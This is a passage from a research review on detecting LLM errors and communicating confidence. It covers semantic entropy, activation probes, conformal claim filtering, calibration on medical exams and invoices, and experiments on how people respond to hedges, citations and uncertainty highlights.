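The method works best on short questions. In tests by Obeso and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.71 on prompts asking for long, detailed answers and 0.60 on medical prompts. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on questions where it lacked a definition it needed. Disagreement across ten answers detected its errors with an AUROC of only 0.62. The figure fell to 0.56 when the missing definition gave a new meaning to a common word, presumably because the model consistently used the ordinary meaning.

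Marking claims this way requires generating five to ten extra answers for every answer shown, then comparing them. A developer can generate the extra answers in parallel, but the marks can't appear until the comparisons are finished.

### Why agreement misses common misconceptions

Repeated answers come from the same model, so they share the errors it learned in training. Suppose a popular myth appears so often in the training text that the model repeats it 95% of the time. There is then a 77% chance that all five answers in a sample will give the myth, with a semantic entropy of zero. Fifty samples would measure the 95% rate more precisely but wouldn't show that the answer is false.

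A forgotten birthday is different because the model's wrong guesses can scatter over hundreds of dates. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) quantifies this contrast. If no single wrong answer has more than $1/L$ of the total probability of error, the model cannot give any wrong answer more than $1/L$ of the time, so any answer it gives more often than that must be right. Agreement above 50% is therefore enough when there are two equally likely wrong answers, but no level of agreement is enough when there is one dominant misconception, because $L$ is then 1. Among questions where the models' most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, much closer to the misconception case than to the birthday case.

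*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared methods for separating right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes that read the model's activations.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked only at errors that a model repeated in all 15 attempts. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Their choice of errors almost guarantees the low scores, because an answer that never varies gets the lowest possible entropy. More importantly, they found that the varying errors became rarer in larger models but the repeated ones did not. Checking whether a model's answers agree may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes that larger models make.

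Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often consistent answers are wrong, using fifty answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the questions are hard. But more reasoning isn't an obvious remedy, because *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that it makes a model's errors more consistent.

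Asking a different model helps with some of these errors. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B always repeated a wrong answer and found that Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. But models can also share a misconception. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. The paper excludes two of the six because they weren't real shared errors, and traces the other four to a convention or shortcut that all the models had learned. A vote among the models cannot flag such cases. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes searching for evidence against a unanimous medical answer and testing whether the model can explain why that evidence doesn't apply.

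### Detectors that read activations

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They chose these details instead of whole claims because each one occupies a definite place in the text. The probe takes the activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ at word fragment $i$, from a layer near the end of the network, and calculates

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

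Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Each name or date gets the highest score within it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong, and averaging would lower the date's score.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the network. Both figures stayed about the same on medical prompts that the probes had not been trained on. Adapters can change what the model writes. In tests on a smaller Llama model, a penalty for departing from the original output kept that change close to zero, and the AUROC was still 0.89.

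The probe adds negligible computation because it uses activations that the model computes anyway, and a mark can appear at the same time as the word it applies to. Most of the expense is in labelling the training data. The full training set had about 25,000 answers, although 2,000 were enough for good results on three other models. A developer also needs access to the model's activations. The companies behind closed models have this access, but their customers generally don't.

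These probes are poor at detecting false relationships between real things. If an answer credits a real judge with a real opinion that someone else wrote, it contains no invented name for the probe to detect. The training labels also merged "not supported" with "insufficient information", so the probe cannot tell a false detail from an obscure one. The labels came from the search-based checker, so its mistakes affect both the training and the reported scores. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

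Reading a second model's activations can improve error detection. Tan and colleagues passed one model's answers through another and combined the scores from probes on both models. For errors that the first model always repeated, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, but it requires running the second model. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies the idea to marking individual word fragments, which is harder than judging a whole answer. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that activation-based probes score lower on this harder task.

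*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for correcting doubtful claims as well as marking them. One probe finds each factual claim, and another estimates how likely it is to be false. If the estimate is high, the model maintains, retracts or corrects the claim in a separate context. During training, two more probes reward good retractions and corrections, at about a ninetieth of the cost of grading each one with a language model and web search.

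With Gemma 3 12B, the full system cut hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made later hallucinations less likely. Only 13 came from fixing the false claims themselves, and 10 came from the model making fewer false claims after training. Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%. The system reached 58% by generating 32 possible corrections and keeping the best, but a single attempt did only slightly worse.

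### What a mark is worth

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, two of them false. A detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average it flags 1.6 false claims and 1.8 true ones, so about 47% of its flags are right. Of the 16.6 claims it leaves unflagged, 0.4 are false, an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 10% for the whole answer.

The next table applies the same calculation to the detectors that Obeso and colleagues measured and counts each name or date as a claim. The last three rows are for long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The search-based checker's figures come from the test with inserted errors, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

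| Detector | AUROC | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | – | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Language model with web search | 0.82 | 81% | 16% | 36% | 2.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 10% | 30% | 7.0% |
| Probe | 0.87 | 65% | 10% | 42% | 4.2% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 10% | 45% | 3.3% |

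The worked example is therefore slightly better than the best of these probes. Even that probe's flags are more useful for deciding which claims to check first than which to disbelieve. A flagged claim is about 13 times as likely to be false as an unflagged one, but still more likely to be true than false.

Flags also become less reliable as the assistant improves. If only one claim in a hundred is false, about 7% of the flags from the detector in the worked example are correct. An answer with 20 correct claims would get at least one flag 88% of the time, assuming the false alarms are independent. A developer can raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more errors.

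### Removing claims with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto showed how to choose the cut-off so that it carries a statistical guarantee. Their method applies conformal prediction, a general way of using past errors to set limits on future ones. A developer collects answers to $n$ questions, splits them into claims, scores each claim for confidence and has people check which claims are true. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off at which every claim above it is true. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, the developer sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

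$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 checked answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method uses the 90th-lowest cut-off. If a new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, the cut-off needed to remove every false claim from its answer is equally likely to fall at any of 100 positions among the old cut-offs. The 90th is therefore high enough at least 90% of the time, and removing every claim that scores below it then leaves no false claims. If removing more claims never makes an answer less accurate, this probability is also at most 91%, so the method isn't needlessly cautious.

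This holds however poor the confidence scores are, but the system has to remove more true claims when they are poor. Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from under 30% to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing only about 10% of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points.

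The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New questions and answers resemble the checked ones.
- The people who checked the claims labelled them correctly.
- Joining the surviving claims into prose neither adds nor drops anything.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it can hold overall but fail on a difficult subject. Setting the cut-off with a small set of checked answers adds chance variation. Mohri and Hashimoto set the cut-off on half of their 50 answers per dataset and tested it on the other half, and the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

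Chen and colleagues tested the cut-off on answers that differed from the checked ones. They set it using claims that GPT-4 had written and applied it to answers from Qwen3 4B. The share of answers with no false claims fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the checked set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. An empty answer counts as fully correct under the guarantee, so a system can meet a strict target by writing very little.

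Removing claims can damage an answer even when every remaining claim is true. In a mathematical solution, a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people with that name and explained that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer was a short, accurate biography of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, with no sign that the name was ambiguous. If the system had marked the low-scoring claims instead of deleting them, the same guarantee would have covered the unmarked claims, and the user could still have seen the other three people.

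## When can a confidence score be trusted within one domain?

A confidence score can be trusted when someone has compared it with known outcomes on at least several hundred similar cases, using the same model and prompt. On medical exam questions, simple corrections based on such comparisons remove most of the calibration error. These corrections don't make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and they can fail when the questions or the model change.

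These comparisons are practical in a narrow domain because experts can grade the outcomes and new questions resemble old ones. The developer also knows roughly how serious an error is and can use that to set the correctness threshold. A general assistant has no single threshold, because errors are more serious on some questions than on others.

The domain may have to be narrower than "medicine". Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 pick out drug names, conditions and other details from 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. The model's confidence was mostly too low on the labels and too high on the X-ray reports, so a single correction for all medical text would not have suited either type of document.

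### Correcting the raw score

The developer first chooses a raw signal, such as stated confidence or the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared the two on 2,487 US medical exam questions. Word probabilities gave better Brier scores for every model, but for GPT-4o the score was only slightly better, at 0.09 against 0.10 for stated confidence.

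The next step is to collect the signal on held-out cases, which are graded questions that played no part in building the system. Suppose the raw score was between 90 and 100 on 1,000 past cases, and the answer was right in 780 of them. The system should then show 78% for new answers in that band. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1000}} \approx 0.026$$

so the true rate is probably between 75% and 81%. With only 100 past cases, the margin would be about 8 points.

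This formula assumes that the cases are independent, but several questions about one patient may all be easy or all be hard. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found that such dependence roughly halved the effective number of cases for receipts and forms. If the same were true here, the margin would be about 3.6 points.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, applied this kind of correction to four open-weight models on 1,552 questions from Spain's exam for trainee specialists. For each of eight yearly exams, they sorted a model's answers on the other seven into ten equal groups by confidence. They then replaced the confidence of each new answer with the accuracy of its group. The models' raw confidence averaged 91% to 99%, but they were right only 62% to 76% of the time. After correction,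 the least confident group scored between 29% and 47%. The exam awards three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. The models therefore never gained by leaving a blank, though a hospital would need a much higher threshold.

A developer with fewer cases can fit a smooth curve instead of calculating a rate for each band. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores for the possible answers by a single number. Platt scaling uses two numbers, $A$ and $B$, to turn a raw confidence $c$ into a corrected one:

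$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(A \log\frac{c}{1-c} + B\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability, $A$ stretches or compresses the scale, and $B$ shifts it. The shift matters for a model that is very confident and usually wrong, because temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. For one very small model, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 68.7 points to 26.2, while Platt scaling cut it to 3.0.

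If a model's stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, no such correction can make it do so. Another model in the same tests, Gemma 3 12B, was right 89.2% of the time on a set of science questions, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. A corrected score would therefore be close to 89% for almost every answer. Medical training doesn't necessarily help either. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B with MedGemma, a version that Google tuned on medical material. MedGemma was less overconfident but 2.3 points less accurate, and its AUROC was practically the same.

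### When a person should take over

The corrected score can decide which answers go to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for this. If an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and a fraction $r$ of answers are still wrong after review, then review is worthwhile when the chance $q$ that the answer is right satisfies

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

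Suppose a review costs \$4 and leaves 2% of answers wrong. If an error costs \$100, answers below 94% should go to a reviewer, including the one that scored 78%. If an error costs \$10, the cut-off is 58% and the system can accept that answer.

The rule assumes that handing over a case doesn't make the reviewer less accurate. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians working without a model. In that situation, $r$ would be higher than the developer measured.

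Uncertain cases can also go to another program instead of a person. In *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026), a language model read standardised descriptions of lung nodules and stated how confident it was that each was malignant. The researchers corrected these confidence scores with Platt scaling and sent uncertain cases to a specialist image model. The language model handled 76.5% of cases on its own, and the combined system separated malignant from benign nodules with an AUROC of 0.92. A specialist image model has reached 0.957 on the same collection of scans, so the language model's advantage is that it needs no training on images.

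### Results on medical exams

Most of the clinical evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, the question bank that Jha and colleagues also used. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from the same bank. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on thousands of questions. The table shows results before any correction, with expected calibration error in percentage points.

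| Study and model | Questions | Raw signal | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boie and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,000 | Stated confidence | 88.6% | 6.0 | – |
| Boie and colleagues: GPT-5 | 2,000 | Stated confidence | 91.1% | 6.3 | – |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues: GPT-5 | 500 | Stated confidence | 82.8% | 4.0 | – |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues: Gemma 3 27B | 1,552 | Answer probabilities | 75.8% | 23 | 0.80 |
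| Mariya: Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 2,816 | Answer probabilities | 56.1% | 38.6 | 0.73 |
| Mariya: Jais 7B, Arabic | 4,927 | Answer probabilities | 30.8% | 30.9 | 0.58 |

The commercial models were fairly well calibrated even without correction, as the best models were on ConfidenceBench. For the small models, temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error, leaving 3.5 to 6.8 points. But the corrected scores for Jais in Arabic were almost useless despite being well calibrated, because most were near 30%, not far above the success rate of a blind guess.

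GPT-5's accuracy differed by 8 points between two studies that used the same question bank. In one, Boie and colleagues asked it to explain each answer and sampled every specialty equally, and either choice could account for some of the gap. A correction fitted in one study might be several points off in the other, so the prompt and the mix of questions are part of the domain.

Boie and colleagues also found that calibration error, averaged over the six models, ranged from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Chance probably exaggerates this range, because with 100 questions per specialty, accuracy alone is uncertain by about 6 points. But *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that reliability varied with specialty and question type. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

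### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Mohri and Hashimoto used to remove doubtful claims, can also give the user a list of possible answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, Mariya's procedure has four steps:

1. For each of $m$ graded questions, find the probability $p$ that the model gave to the correct option.
2. Calculate $1 - p$, which is large when the right answer would have surprised the model.
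3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of errors allowed. Call it $t$.
4. For a new question, list every option whose own value of $1 - p$ is at most $t$.

With 999 graded questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $t$ is the 900th value. If $t$ is 0.88, the list includes every option the model gives at least a 12% chance. For a new question with probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, the user would see the first two options.

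As with Mohri and Hashimoto's cut-off, the guarantee holds for any model, as long as new questions come from the same mix as the graded ones. In all 24 of Mariya's settings, the success rate was within 0.6 points of its target. But a weak model needs long lists to reach the target. At the 90% target, the lists contained on average 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic. A list chosen at random would need 90% of the options, so the Jais lists were barely more informative than random ones.

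In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used the length of these lists to measure uncertainty on MedAbstain, a benchmark they published in January. It has four versions of each medical exam question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with essential details removed, and one with both changes. They used 30% of the questions for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. Accuracy was generally lower when the lists were longer. However, removing essential details lengthened the lists much less than adding the option to abstain did, so list length was a poor sign of missing information.

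Human reviewers then judged a sample of the questions that had both changes and thought abstaining was right for 77.6% of them. The model abstained on only 13.2% of those, and 71.4% of all its abstentions were justified. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, where 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them justifiably. Random abstentions would have been justified about as often, although seven cases are too few to say much.

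### Why an average guarantee can fail some patients

Suppose 90% of patients are typical, and the lists contain the right answer for 92% of them but for only 72% of the other patients. The overall rate is still 90%, so a developer who checked only that rate would miss the lower rate among the other patients.

In Shrestha and Kim's study of drug labels, 97.7% of the extracted details were right overall, so a 5% error limit allowed the system to accept all of them. But in the sections on use in children, only 74.3% were right, and no confidence cut-off could bring the error rate there below 5%.

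Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, studied forecasts of Alzheimer's disease from specialised statistical models, not a chatbot. Each forecast came with a range that should have contained the later measurements 90% of the time. In one group of patients with more severe symptoms, it did so 83% of the time. That figure comes from only 40 visits, but the ranges for groups at higher clinical risk were 6.1 points below the 90% target on average, while those for demographic groups, such as older or less educated patients, met it on average.

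Forecasts for severely ill patients miss by more, so a range based on all patients is too narrow for them. Collecting more data on typical patients doesn't help. The developer can calibrate each group separately, but small groups then have too few cases. If the range is as wide as the largest past error among $n$ patients, it covers the next patient with probability $n/(n+1)$. Nine patients allow 90% coverage, and a 95% target needs at least 19. In one study with separate calibration and a 95% target, the ranges covered only 58% of visits by people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The researchers restored coverage to the target for nearly every high-risk group by calibrating groups separately, pooling more data for each and never making a range narrower than the one based on all patients.

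*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case without strong assumptions. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set of graded cases can also give poor coverage. With a 90% target, true coverage typically varies by about 3 points from one set of 99 graded cases to another, and by about 1 point with sets of 999.

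### Invoices and receipts

Document processing suits confidence scores because a developer can check an extracted value against the rest of the page. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this, which they built at the Singapore bank OCBC and tested on three public collections of invoices and order forms. For each value the model extracts, the system checks whether the print is legible, whether the value is where similar documents usually have it, and whether the figures add up. It also compares the value with a second model's reading. A small statistical model combines the results into one probability.

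The AUROC was 0.54 to 0.74 for the models' stated confidence and rose to 0.90 to 0.99. With errors limited to 10% of accepted values, the system could approve 49% to 72% of values without human review, compared with at most 7% using the models' own confidence signals. A bank might still not tolerate a 10% error rate on payments.

Gurram's tests on receipts show how easily such a limit can fail. When he fitted the score and chose its cut-off on the same cases, 12.7% of accepted values were wrong, against a limit of 10%. Using separate cases lowered the rate to 9.2%, but the system then accepted 26.6% of values instead of 41.6%. Under a stricter guarantee, which treated each receipt as one case, it accepted only 6%. Grading errors also affected the results. When people checked a sample of the values accepted under a 10% limit, they found only 1.3% wrong. The automatic grader had marked some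 correct values as wrong, so the system accepted fewer values than it could have.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

The best-known example outside chat is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It gives each residue, one amino acid in the protein's chain, a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The score predicts how closely the distances between that residue and its neighbours will match an experimental measurement. Biologists usually treat scores above 90 as very reliable and avoid interpreting regions below 50. In *Nature* in 2021, John Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold's scores with experimental results for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76.

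AlphaFold's developers had several advantages over the makers of a chatbot. A public archive held well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures, so the network could learn to predict its own accuracy during training. A formula can grade each prediction without a human judge. Every input is also of the same kind, a sequence of amino acids. But two parts of a protein can both score highly even when AlphaFold has their positions relative to each other wrong, so it provides a separate confidence estimate for relative position.

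### Recognising questions outside the tested domain

A general assistant has to decide whether each question belongs to a domain in which its confidence score has been tested. When most questions fall outside that domain, even a low error rate can lead the assistant to show many untested scores. Suppose 50 questions in 1,000 belong to the domain, and a filter accepts 95% of those but also 2% of the rest. The assistant would show about 66 scores, and 19 of them, or 29%, would be for questions outside the tested domain.

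Recognising a question's topic isn't enough to tell whether a confidence score can be trusted. Tahermazandarani and colleagues took the 500 medical questions on which GPT-5 had a calibration error of 4 points and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and its calibration error rose to 60 points. The test is a little unfair, because the questions contained enough information and lacked only the correct option. But any filter based on topic would have let these questions through, and would probably also have let through the second set of factual questions, on which Terven and colleagues' selector did badly.

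A better filter compares each new case with the graded ones. Jin and colleagues' system looks up past documents with a similar layout, and the number of close matches influenced its score more than any other factor. An invoice in an unfamiliar format therefore gets a lower score and is more likely to go to a person. Comparing cases is harder in conversation, because two questions can look alike but differ in a detail that changes the answer.

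The simplest solution is to restrict what users can enter. A tool that accepts only invoices or only chest X-ray reports needs a much less capable filter than an open chat box. Developers can count the unfamiliar cases that still arrive. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims that uses a general template for any document type it doesn't recognise. The paper recommends building a specialised template once a new format exceeds 5% of the volume. Developers could similarly withhold confidence scores for a new kind of question until they have enough graded cases.

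### After a model update

A correction is specific to the model it was fitted to. The evidence on model updates is indirect, but it suggests that even similar models need different corrections. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted details from the X-ray reports about equally well, but with a 10% error limit, Shrestha and Kim's method accepted 80.4% of Llama's details and 40.7% of GPT-4.1's. For findings that were definitely present, the cut-off was 50% confidence for Llama and 99.8% for GPT-4.1. A developer who switched from Llama to GPT-4.1 and kept the old cut-off would probably have accepted nearly all of these findings, about 17% of which were wrong.

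Before an update, the developer can run the new model on the old graded cases and refit the correction. This takes little work for multiple-choice questions and extracted values, but people may have to grade the new answers to open-ended questions. The cases have to stay out of the new model's training data, or the results will look too good.

The questions can change even if the model doesn't, as when suppliers redesign their invoices or doctors adopt a new treatment. To detect such a change, the developer has to grade a random sample of the answers the system accepted. If staff check only the low-scoring answers, nobody learns how often the high-scoring ones are wrong. The sample also has to be fairly large. If the system shows 78% and the true rate has fallen to 72%, a check of 100 answers could easily miss the drop, while a check of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal it. In medicine,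 the outcome may not be known for months, and the system could show an outdated score until then.

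## How do people respond to declined answers, citations, flags and scores?

People reject more of an assistant's wrong answers when it expresses doubt in the first person or links to real, relevant pages. They still accept many wrong answers, and in everyday use they rarely open the links. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested highlights and confidence scores in three formats, and none improved decisions. The main experiment on declined answers measured satisfaction instead of decisions, and people liked a refusal less than a false answer.

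*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. A citation or score can change either without improving people's decisions, so the most useful experiments count correct decisions. In three such experiments, participants saw eight questions, each with an AI answer, and then gave their own answers. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything. Villavicencio and colleagues also asked medical questions, of 192 people, and supplied links and a search box. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested 308 people on little-known facts. They could open the links in the answers but were not supposed to do their own searches.

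| Experiment | Added to the AI's answers | Correct decisions without it | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but…" on half of them | 63.9% | 72.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | "It's not clear, but…" on half of them | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Three links, no explanation | 44.5% | 52.6% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Three links below an explanation | 47.7% | 51.5% |
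| Villavicencio and colleagues | One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | A score for each reasoning step | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Highlights on uncertain words | 65.7% | 64.8% |

The percentages for links are averages over right and wrong AI answers, calculated from the published figures. They are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Chance could explain the smaller gain in the second row and all the differences in the last three rows.

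These designs favor caution because, if half of an assistant's answers are wrong, almost anything that makes people hesitate will help them. Current assistants with search answer far more than half of simple factual questions correctly, so the same hesitation would help less and would sometimes lead people to reject a correct answer.

### Judging an answer by its wording

Without any of these measures, people can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read a model's answers with its usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities for the same answers. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that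 was missing from the explanations.

In a second set of experiments, long explanations raised the 179 participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model wrote only a short sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is much too large for that.

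Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They had shown people low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of each answer, and they kept only the responses to versions that matched the model's probability. People's confidence became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

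The likely reason is that the participants had nothing better to put in place of a doubtful answer. The questions were hard, and participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The same limit applies to reliable stated confidence, because knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can check it, ask somebody else or put off the decision.

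Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could check answers online. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure, but", compared with 23% of the answers without that phrase. The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Participants still made better decisions with the hedges, so the gain came from extra caution. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should help more, but the experiment didn't test this.

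### Links that people rarely open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, adding links to three sources cut the share of people who agreed with a wrong AI answer given without an explanation from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the AI was right, adding sources raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4%. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People were therefore least likely to agree with a wrong answer when it came with sources alone, and most likely to agree with a right one when it came with sources and an explanation.

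When the AI was wrong, 37.0% of people who opened a source answered correctly, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't, so most people still got the question wrong even after opening a source. The comparison may also overstate how much opening a source helps, since careful people are more likely to click. All the links in this experiment worked and were relevant, which is better than users can expect from the long research reports described earlier.

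How often people check depends heavily on the setting:

- In a preliminary study for the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call with a researcher watching, and they opened sources in 64% of the cases where they had them.
- In the online experiment, people opened a source 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.
- Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot whatever they wanted. Those with citations checked them on 9.8% of answers, and moving the mouse over the citation counted as a check.
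- Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

The settings differ in other ways, but experiments probably overstate how much people check. Pew's figure is a little too low, because Pew recorded at most three links per summary. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, also don't need checking. But people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to a page with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to a page without one, so the summary was apparently the last thing many of them read.

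An irrelevant citation can make people trust an answer more if they don't open the link. Ding and colleagues gave some participants citations taken at random from other people's questions. Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, and the paper reports that this held even for random citations, though people trusted those less than genuine ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. The effect of random citations disappeared once people looked at them. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, against 7.73 for answers with no citation. The experiment measured only trust, not whether anyone acted on a false answer because of a citation.

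### Highlights and scores

Villavicencio and colleagues ran the closest test of claim flags and confidence scores. Four groups read the same answers from GPT-4o mini, an old model. The first saw no sign of uncertainty. The second saw the model's stated uncertainty as a single bar. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw red highlights on words the model had given a low probability.

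The highlights made people more likely to agree with the AI both when it was right (88.6%, up from 82.7%) and when it was wrong (57.3%, up from 51.7%). The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked links on an estimated 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Some may have felt that the diagram was a substitute for checking. One participant wrote that there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information.

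This result is discouraging, but the experiment did not test good flags. The highlights marked improbable words rather than doubtful claims, and a word can be improbable because the model had several equally good ways to phrase a true statement. The researchers also kept scores that were too confident on wrong answers, because current methods often produce such scores. Scores checked against known outcomes, or flags that link to contradicting evidence, might work better. The experiment had 48 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy.

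Explaining an AI's uncertainty scores may not make them more useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested this with about 200 people. Some received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict and some neither. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and their self-reported reliance did not differ either. They were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain, so they took some notice of its certainty without needing the explanation.

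### Repeated warnings and unmarked claims

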